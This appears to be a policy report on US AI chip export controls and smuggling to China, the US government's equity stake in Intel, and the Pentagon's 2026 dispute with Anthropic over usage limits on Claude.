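*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the text of the rule, in which the bureau says it wants to hinder companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. The bureau no longer needs to assume that a model has a military use, so the rule can cover chips used for a commercial product such as a shopping assistant. The list of countries is the one that Washington uses for arms embargoes.

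The administration is still divided over enforcement. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which normally writes export rules. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had accused Commerce of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Congress is considering bills that would let it review chip licences, press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment, and require Commerce to track where chips go. Tracking chips might also one day help verify an agreement between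 states.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How many chips China gets illegally

Estimates of smuggling usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", based on how much arithmetic each can do. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's total AI compute, and three times the compute of the H20s China bought legally before the April 2025 ban.

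Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for most of that total. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch arrived at about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. Both methods depend heavily on guesses, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. For example, Epoch assumed that the authorities and journalists had caught about a quarter of diverted chips, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

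CNAS (2025), whose method Epoch partly borrowed, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites and estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a report that smugglers deceived inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

Customs records provide a separate check on how many restricted chips reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues found similar gaps in trade with Taiwan, and say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a little over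 a million chips. Many would be newer models with more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the total is well above Epoch's median estimate, although it also covers most of 2026. Some of the gap in the trade figures comes from ordinary servers, and some from countries recording the same shipments differently. The average price of the servers, $350,000 to $450,000, is harder to explain unless many of them contained AI chips.

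### What military-civil fusion means in practice

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. Under this policy, the armed forces open contracts to private firms, including for autonomous systems. Defence laboratories share work with universities, and officials write technical standards that suit both military and civilian use. The policy is partly an attempt to fix a weakness in Chinese procurement, which large state-owned arms companies had dominated and private firms found hard to enter. Chinese officials have used the term less since Washington made the policy a reason for sanctions.

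The United States has also wanted civilian technology for its armed forces since the invention of the integrated circuit. But a Chinese company is much less able to refuse than an American one, and foreigners are much less likely to find out what it agreed to. That is a good reason for suspicion, but we can't infer from it how many advanced chips the Chinese military uses.

*Silicon Twist* (2022), by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University, is the best-known attempt to count the AI chips China's military buys. They searched about 66,000 military purchase records from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. The records leave out classified purchases, and demand must have grown since then. But even if the military now needs hundreds or thousands of chips, it can get them from a smuggling trade that handles hundreds of thousands. Limits on sales to all of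 China therefore can't reliably deny the armed forces a small cluster for recognising targets or simulating weapons. They might hold back the largest models, which take tens of thousands of chips to train, so the military argument for the controls depends on how much frontier AI will matter in war.

### State funds, SMIC and Huawei

China's effort to make its own chips began before the US controls. The government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014. The fund buys shares in chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state banks and state firms. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Much of the earlier money was wasted or misused. A project to build an advanced chip factory in Wuhan collapsed without producing chips, and in 2022 investigators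 detained several of the fund's managers for suspected corruption.

The size of the fund's third round shows at most a modest reaction to American pressure, though people often cite it as a response to that pressure. The third round was slightly larger than the first two combined, but the second was already 47 per cent larger than the first. At that growth rate, the third would have reached about 300 billion yuan even without US controls. This estimate is rough, because two earlier rounds are too few to establish a reliable trend.

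China's most advanced foundry is SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell SMIC an extreme ultraviolet machine, so SMIC uses the older deep ultraviolet type, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. That wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits each fine layer into several patterns and prints them in turn. Every exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and more chips fail.

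SMIC has shown that the method works. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made by a 7-nanometre process. The United States had cut Huawei, a telecoms company, off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC had sold 7-nanometre chips since 2018. Analysts had found a similar SMIC process in a simple bitcoin-mining chip in July 2022, before the US rules of October 2022 existed, though many commentators later took the phone as proof that those rules had failed.

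AI processors are much larger than phone chips, so each is more likely to contain a defect. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, meaning the share that work, had risen from about 20 per cent to nearly 40 in a year, enough to double output from the same machines. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Nvidia sells several million AI chips a year. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026.

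Some of China's AI chip production relies on foreign parts. TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer, Sophgo, in 2024 after an analyst firm found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor, and Huawei seems to have built up a large stock of TSMC's chips. Huawei also stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Memory has since become at least as serious a limit as processors, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to fill the gap.

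Huawei's chips also perform worse than Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C scores about 12,500 on the TPP scale, nearly 80 per cent of an H100's score, but *Regulations and implications* puts its actual performance at 60 per cent. Software probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. One of its systems joins 384 of them to do about 1.7 times the arithmetic of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, using nearly four times the electricity. China has enough electricity to tolerate this, as long as Huawei can make enough chips.

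China's long-run ability to make its own advanced chips depends heavily on lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, whose staff included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. ASML took nearly two decades to get from a prototype to commercial production, though China has the advantage of knowing that it can be done and can take apart older machines to see how.

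### China's own controls, and Chinese models in American firms

China has begun to copy the United States by imposing export controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its limits on memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban a year later. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

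The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public would be exempt and open-source exports would get simpler licences. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The ministry says preventing misuse is one of its aims. The exemptions would also protect one of China's main successes in AI, the spread of models that anyone can download.

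That success now worries some in Congress. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report finding that American start-ups and large companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they were cheap, good and easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), an article in The Record, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the chairs' examples. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. They fear that removing the models later would take years. Chinese officials have had similar worries about American chips.

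### Have the controls slowed China down?

The controls have probably reduced China's compute. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's at the end of 2025, which implies that China had roughly 9 per cent of the world total. Before the 2023 revision of the controls, Nvidia got 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue from China and a few other restricted markets. Shares of revenue and compute are not directly comparable, and an American spending boom would have reduced China's share anyway, but the drop is so large that the controls probably contributed to it.

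Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips but had gone back to Nvidia's after persistent failures. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years.

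The controls have had less effect on the models themselves. In December 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by months, and the concerns in the House report make sense only if Chinese models are good. The shortage of chips encouraged Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently, and the engineers can also learn from the outputs of American models. A company without enough chips to serve users around the world has more reason to let customers download a model and run it on their own hardware. The controls may therefore have helped to produce the open models that the House chairs complain about, although Chinese firms also had commercial reasons to release them.

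There is very little evidence of how the controls have affected the Chinese military. Most weapons use older chips that the controls don't cover, and neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes anything that would show whether a shortage of compute has delayed a weapon, a cyber operation or a planning system.

The controls have also helped China's chip industry, mainly by giving it customers. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei, but since then they have often had no choice. Their orders let Huawei improve through practice, as the US Air Force's orders did for Texas Instruments in the 1960s. Beijing has since reinforced this by holding back the H200. James even says that domestic chips have already cornered the Chinese market.

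Chipmakers can improve their yields with practice, but only if they have the machines. The US ban on chip sales to China increases demand for Chinese chips, while the ban on equipment sales limits how many China can make. The equipment rules came late and left gaps. In the first three quarters of 2024, nearly half of ASML's machine sales were to China. Most were older models, which Chinese firms were buying while they still could.

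Whether to sell the H200 to China depends largely on whether Huawei is limited more by demand or by production. Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on its software and take business away from Huawei. That would be right if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell. But as long as it lacks memory and good yields, it can sell everything it makes, and American chips add to China's total. *Regulations and implications* calculates that the January rule could admit up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. On those figures, supporters of the controls have the stronger case for now, but it will weaken as Chinese production grows.

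### Do the controls feed the rivalry?

The main argument for the controls is that they delay a rival. If general AI could give one state a large military advantage, even a year's delay might matter, and the United States would be foolish to sell a rival the means of catching up. Supporters also point to the Cold War. Kumar credits the denial of chips to the Soviet Union with crippling its precision weapons and its economy, and even with "costing it the Cold War". That last claim is too strong, because the Soviet collapse had many causes. China also differs from the Soviet Union in the ways most relevant to chip controls, since it has a huge market for electronics and makes a large share of the world's older chips.

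Critics answer that the policy creates some of the danger it is supposed to prevent. In Richardson's equation, export controls are meant to raise *a*, the drag of cost, on the rival's side, but they may also raise *k*, the strength of the rival's reaction. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" makes this more likely because it has no stopping point, so every Chinese advance becomes a reason for another restriction. China could perhaps accept an American rule against selling chips to its nuclear weapons laboratories, but a Chinese planner could reasonably read the broader goal as an attempt to keep the country permanently behind.

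The record supports part of this criticism. Beijing's ban on metals followed an American rule by one day, its proposed AI controls resemble American ones, and it now turns away chips that its own companies want. But China had set up the Big Fund and was seeking independence in chips years before October 2022, and its leaders would hardly have abandoned these efforts if Washington had kept selling it chips. The American controls seem to have sped up and hardened a policy that China already had.

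The reversals may have made matters worse. If the United States had kept to a steady rule limited to military buyers, Beijing would have known what Washington objected to. Instead, the United States banned the H20, released it in a deal over metals, approved a chip more than six times as powerful, and then closed off rented computing power. Chinese companies can't count on American supply even if they would like to. American companies have trouble planning too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make one of them, Anthropic, withdraw two of its models.

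The most serious worry about the US limits is that they weaken China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. China used to depend on Taiwan's TSMC for its best AI chips, as the United States still does, so both governments had a reason to keep the island's fabs running. If US rules deny China TSMC's best chips, China has less to lose from a war that destroys the fabs, while the United States would lose as much as before. Nobody knows how much chips affect Chinese leaders' thinking about Taiwan, and they may matter very little compared with nationalism and the military balance. The danger also grows as China's own chip industry improves, because China would need TSMC even less if it could supply itself.

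## The US government's stake in Intel

Export controls can keep American chips out of China, but they do not reduce America's own reliance on Taiwan. To lessen that reliance, the US government began offering grants in 2022 to companies that build fabs in the United States. In August 2025 it converted the unpaid grants to Intel, the largest recipient, into a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the company. More than a third of the money for the stake came from a programme to make chips for the armed forces.

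### Grants for factories, and a programme for military chips

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022 and provided about $52 billion, largely for grants to chipmakers. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reports that American factories made around 37 per cent of the world's chips in the 1990s but only 12 per cent by 2024. The Commerce Department controls most of the money, while the Pentagon received $2 billion for a network of universities and small firms that turn laboratory work into prototypes.

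Intel was the world's largest chip manufacturer until TSMC overtook it in about 2017. It missed the market for phone chips and most of the AI boom, and did not decide to build up a foundry business until 2021. It lost about $19 billion in 2024. That November, the Commerce Department agreed to award Intel up to $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Commerce would pay as Intel reached agreed milestones, and could withhold or cancel the money if Intel missed a completion date.

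The military programme, Secure Enclave, is separate, funded by the Commerce Department with CHIPS Act money and managed by the Pentagon. In September 2024 the two departments awarded Intel up to $3 billion to set up a complete American production line for the advanced chips the armed forces need. The Pentagon had lacked such a line since its Trusted Foundry supplier, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing the newest chips.

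Albon says the money goes mainly into improving commercial fabs. The funding builds on an earlier Pentagon project, also with Intel, to show that the military could securely use a modern commercial fab without having a closed one of its own. Intel's other customers could therefore benefit from some of the same equipment. Outsiders can't tell how Intel must divide its capacity between those customers and the Pentagon, because the terms are secret. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who is suing the company's directors and the Commerce Department over the government's stake, says in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that Intel refused to hand over the Secure Enclave documents, citing confidentiality.

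### What the government bought

On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion in its shares, all of it money that Intel had already won in grants. Including the grants already paid to Intel, the total came to $11.1 billion.

| Source of the money | Amount ($ billion) | What changed in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants already paid | 2.2 | The government gave up its rights to reclaim the money or share in profits |
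| CHIPS Act grants not yet paid | 5.7 | The government agreed to pay early, in return for shares |
| Secure Enclave | 3.2 | The government got shares, but Intel must still do the military work |

The government paid $20.47 for each of 433.3 million new shares. They equalled 9.9 per cent of the shares that existed that June, or about 9 per cent of the total after Intel issued them. Trump said the shares were worth about $11 billion, which would mean the government got a discount of nearly a fifth.

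The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information. With limited exceptions, it must vote as the board recommends. Paisner objects to this clause because it gives the directors control of a large block of votes that other shareholders might have used against them.

A warrant attached to the deal restricts Intel more than the voting shares do. It lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 per cent before late August 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that four former Intel directors had argued in the month of the deal for separating the foundry from the rest of the company, partly on grounds of national security. The warrant makes a separation expensive for Intel's other shareholders, so the government has taken a side on the question even though it calls itself a passive owner. At Trump's valuation,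 the warrant would have let the government buy the shares for a little over $1 billion less than they were worth. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) gives a price of $57.40 for late November 2026, which raises the difference to about $9 billion.

The government also gave up much of its say over the factories. Paisner quotes a clause that, as far as the law allows, treats Intel's obligations under the grant agreement as discharged "other than with respect to Secure Enclave". Commerce could previously stop paying if Intel failed to finish a factory on time. It now has shares instead, while Intel's duties to the Pentagon under Secure Enclave remain.

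### How Intel came to agree

Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing". That month his administration put Intel's remaining grants on hold to renegotiate them. By the end of June Intel had asked for a further $850 million that it said it had already earned.

On 5 August Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, wrote to Intel's chairman about the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. He asked about Tan's investments in Chinese technology firms, eight of which reportedly had links to the Chinese armed forces. He also raised the case of Cadence, a company Tan used to run, which had pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Two days later Trump demanded that Tan resign (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being 'highly conflicted,' demands resignation*). Tan went to the White House on 11 August. Trump said afterwards that Tan had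 come in "wanting to keep his job" and had "ended up giving us $10 billion".

Court documents made public in November 2026 describe what followed, according to a WIRED report summarised in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce a deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that Intel consider the value of having the administration on its side, including in its dealings with customers. According to the board's minutes, the proposed terms were not "attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later.

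Intel's lawyers deny that the directors gave in to extortion. They say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. But Intel could have obtained faster payment and still had no real choice about giving up the shares. The notes of Shapiro's words are Intel's own, and neither Commerce nor the White House answered WIRED's questions. However, Intel made the notes before the lawsuit, and they hurt its defence more than they help it, so they are fairly strong evidence of pressure.

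The deal's legality is disputed. Paisner argues that no law lets the government take shares in a listed company in this way, and that Intel got nothing for them except money it was already due. The Justice Department answers that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the administration's reading of such laws potentially illegal, because earlier administrations had used them for loans, grants and subsidies. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might find the transaction void.

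Coercion would not necessarily make the deal unlawful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized steel mills over their owners' objections. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that the companies in the recent deals, by contrast, formally consented, even if some may have done so under duress. Formal consent makes it harder for a company to complain afterwards, and may explain why a shareholder brought the challenge to the Intel deal.

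Paisner sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026. Commerce moved the case to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Justia's docket for *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that Intel's side and Commerce asked Judge Richard Andrews in May to dismiss the case, and the court set a hearing for 10 December. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge mainly considers whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so even a ruling for Paisner would not establish that the government coerced Intel.

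### More shares, and limits from Congress

The Commerce Department has since taken shares in companies much smaller than Intel. In May 2026, NIST, the Commerce agency that publishes the CHIPS research awards, announced funding for quantum-computing companies in return for a minority stake in each (NIST, 2026). In June, it announced funding on the same condition for SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new materials (NIST, 2026).

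On 29 July the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with seven more companies, worth up to $874 million. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million to build optical links into AI processors, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory. The other five are Multibeam, Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA and Aeluma. Commerce would take a non-controlling minority stake in each company, but it had yet to approve the final awards. Most of the work is for data centres, and the announcement mentions defence systems only in a list of possible uses, alongside drug discovery and finance. OBSIDIA's $34 million project comes closest to addressing a military concern, because it would detect counterfeit and sabotaged components.

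In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had not fully carried out the chip programmes that Congress ordered in 2021. Manufacturing Dive reports that the auditors asked for detailed plans for the research money.

The Pentagon has become an investor too. It took a $400 million stake in a producer of rare earths in July 2025 and a $1 billion stake in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, an arms company, in April 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to authorise such investments but restrict them. Government Executive's *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes the main limits:

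- investments of no more than $500 million, half the size of the L3Harris deal;
- no more than 40 per cent of the total equity invested in a company;
- only critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress of its investments and check for conflicts of interest before it paid. The Senate Armed Services Committee, according to its summary, would withhold money from the Pentagon's new Economic Defense Unit until the defence secretary certified that the department had no board seats or voting control in any company it partly owned.

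These limits would stop the Pentagon from using the new investment account to buy a stake in a chipmaker. They would not affect the Intel stake, because the Commerce Department holds those shares. An administration could also use Commerce again to acquire a stake in another chip company.

The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December 2026, includes a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor requirements. The timing is odd, because the government had by then committed more than $3 billion to military chip production at Intel, and it suggests that lawmakers still don't have a figure they trust for how many chips the armed forces need.

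### Does the military now decide what Intel makes?

Intel's managers still choose its products, and they are looking for commercial customers. Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (May 2026) reported that Apple and Tesla were interested in using Intel's fabs. The government has promised to vote with the board, so it could not use its shares to make Intel drop a phone chip in favour of a missile chip.

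The military money is also small compared with Intel's total investment. Secure Enclave supplied $3.2 billion, or 36 per cent of the price of the shares, but that is only about 3 per cent of the more than $100 billion that Intel says it is investing in its American sites. Military demand is a similarly small share of the whole chip market. No chipmaker could fill a modern fab with military orders, as the Air Force's suppliers could fill their plants in the early 1960s.

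The government's shares in Intel do not give the Pentagon's orders priority, though the secret Secure Enclave terms may. The president could already use the Defense Production Act to put defence contracts ahead of others at Intel or any other American chipmaker, regardless of who owned its shares. Because military orders are small, other customers would usually notice little delay. The delay might be greater when Intel starts up a new process, because yields are still low and even a modest military order could take many of the good chips.

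A state can finance fabs, and even own part of them, for mainly civilian reasons, as in Japan and Europe. Japan has offered up to 1.2 trillion yen (about $8 billion) for two TSMC-led plants in Kumamoto, whose minority owners include Sony and Toyota. It has also changed its law to let the state buy shares in Rapidus, a start-up trying to make leading-edge chips. Germany is giving 5 billion euros to a Dresden plant that TSMC shares with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which mostly serve carmakers and industry. China's Big Fund also takes shares in chip companies, so the US stake in Intel brings American policy closer to China's in this respect.

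Europe's rules on priority orders go further than Intel's share agreement. In a declared chip crisis, the European Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission order certain fabs to serve critical sectors first. Those sectors include hospitals, transport and energy as well as defence, and the conditions are public. Publishing equivalent American rules would answer most of the questions about Secure Enclave without revealing any chip designs.

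On this evidence, Intel is not militarised in the sense of making mainly what the armed forces want. The rules it works under have moved somewhat in that direction, because the August agreement kept only the military obligations. The larger change is that Intel now depends more on the administration's goodwill, and an administration could use that dependence for military or other purposes.

### Security of supply, coercion and favouritism

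The case for helping Intel is strong. Trump wants more chips made in the United States to keep the country's lead over China in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge processors in the United States. TSMC has fabs in Arizona, but it does its most important research in Taiwan. If Intel gave up manufacturing, a war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could leave the Pentagon and American AI companies dependent on TSMC's Arizona fabs while the company's headquarters was under attack.

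This argument supports giving Intel money, which the government had already agreed to do, but not taking shares in return. Supporters can point to the return for taxpayers. The government's holding was worth nearly $25 billion by late November 2026, which is excellent so far, but a high share price doesn't guarantee that Intel will build any particular factory. Tan had announced in July 2025 that Intel would slow construction in Ohio to match demand, and a month later the government gave up most of its power to penalise delay. Intel's best answer is that a company losing billions needed money it could rely on, and that investors would hesitate to add their own while Washington could still take the grants back. This is plausible, but the government could have relaxed the grant conditions without taking a share of the company.

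Coercing Intel may make future subsidies less effective. A month before Trump took office, Intel's finance chief called the grant agreement "ironclad". If each new president can reopen a signed award, a chipmaker planning a fab that takes years to build will count on less of the money, and the government will have to offer more to get the same factory. The episode also weakened the security argument that began it. If Tan's Chinese investments endangered military chips, the government's purchase of shares did not remove the danger, and Tan kept his job.

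Commerce's several roles create a risk of favouritism. The department owns part of Intel, decides which of Intel's rivals receive CHIPS Act money, and licenses the exports of Nvidia and AMD, which compete with Intel and are also potential customers for its foundry. In September 2025, a month after the government's purchase, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had no part in the decision, and there were commercial reasons for it, since the companies planned to design processors together. But Shapiro had told Intel that the administration's support could help it with customers, and a company that needs export licences from Commerce has an obvious reason to be generous to a business that Commerce partly owns.

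## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Intel's directors accepted the government's terms within days, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and sued when the government punished it. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a company can sell AI to armed forces and still limit how they use it.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The ruling, by Judge Rita Lin, draws on emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic supplied them with Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than its commercial customers had. The agencies could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon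 cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Two prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic prohibited the first because it thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and the second because it thought Claude was too unreliable to make lethal decisions by itself. Better models might eventually resolve the concern about weapons, but they would worsen the one about surveillance.

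Both limits were written rules that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else and then complain, sue or stop supplying new versions. The limits therefore protected the public less, and restricted the Pentagon less, than one would think from the argument over them.

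In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials, in a new AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

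Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to comply. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

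### OpenAI's contract

That same night OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the extracts OpenAI published, its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI also planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safety software. Within days it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

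The government's own rules set the limit in OpenAI's clause on weapons. Pentagon policy does not forbid weapons that work without a human operator, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. If it did, OpenAI's limit would change too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. That probably explains why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's.

Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, and OpenAI's control over its own software may give it a practical check that Anthropic never had, though only for as long as the Pentagon tolerates it.

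### What the Defense Production Act can do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its three main powers work differently.

The first lets an official attach a priority rating to an order, which the company must then accept and fill ahead of unrated ones. A higher rating, reserved for the most urgent programmes, takes precedence over the ordinary one. The Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of orders a year, most of them for routine equipment. A rating could give the armed forces priority access to an AI company's models or computing capacity.

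Allocation goes further by letting the president decide how producers divide materials, services and facilities between users. A president could in principle reserve part of a data centre for military work. But to control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption. Presidents have rarely used allocation since the Cold War.

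Under the investment power, the government can use grants, loans and promises to buy, but not compulsion, to get companies to build capacity they would not build on their own.

(The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that provision in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump cancelled the requirement in 2025.)

A rated order would have been enough to get the existing model delivered faster on the existing terms, but the Pentagon wanted Claude "without the restrictions", which meant deleting two clauses from those terms. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". No court has decided whether usage rules like Anthropic's count as such terms. Anthropic could have argued that they do, since all its customers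 accept some version of them. The government could have replied that the phrase covers prices and delivery and does not let a seller restrict how the military uses what it buys.

Changing the model itself would be harder to justify. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, and some of that training carries over to Claude Gov, so it might still refuse some tasks even without contractual limits. Engineers would have to train a different model to remove those refusals, and the same regulations let a company turn down an order for an item it does not supply. The government's best precedent is from 2020, when Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, and nobody there objected to doing so. Anthropic would also have argued that the government cannot compel people to write software that expresses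 values they reject, an untested free-speech claim under the First Amendment.

Hegseth never carried out this threat. A court fight over the act would have been risky for both sides, and he had another option that did not require the company's cooperation.

### Why Congress wrote the supply chain laws

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that the globalisation of the computer industry had exposed military systems to attack through their components. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon identified these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

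Before excluding a supplier under this law, the Pentagon must take several steps:

- obtain a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence;
- consult its procurement officials;
- find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available;
- explain to Congress which lesser measures it considered and why they would not do.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, dates from 2018, when Congress was worried about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment. Its definition of risk is wider than the first law's, because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond. An agency that finds an urgent threat to national security can act first and hear the supplier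 later, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic's case as urgent.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes the power as one "normally reserved for foreign adversaries". Anthropic is an American company that the Pentagon had cleared for secret work.

### Two courts, two answers

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, while the 2010 law has no such rule. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

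| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
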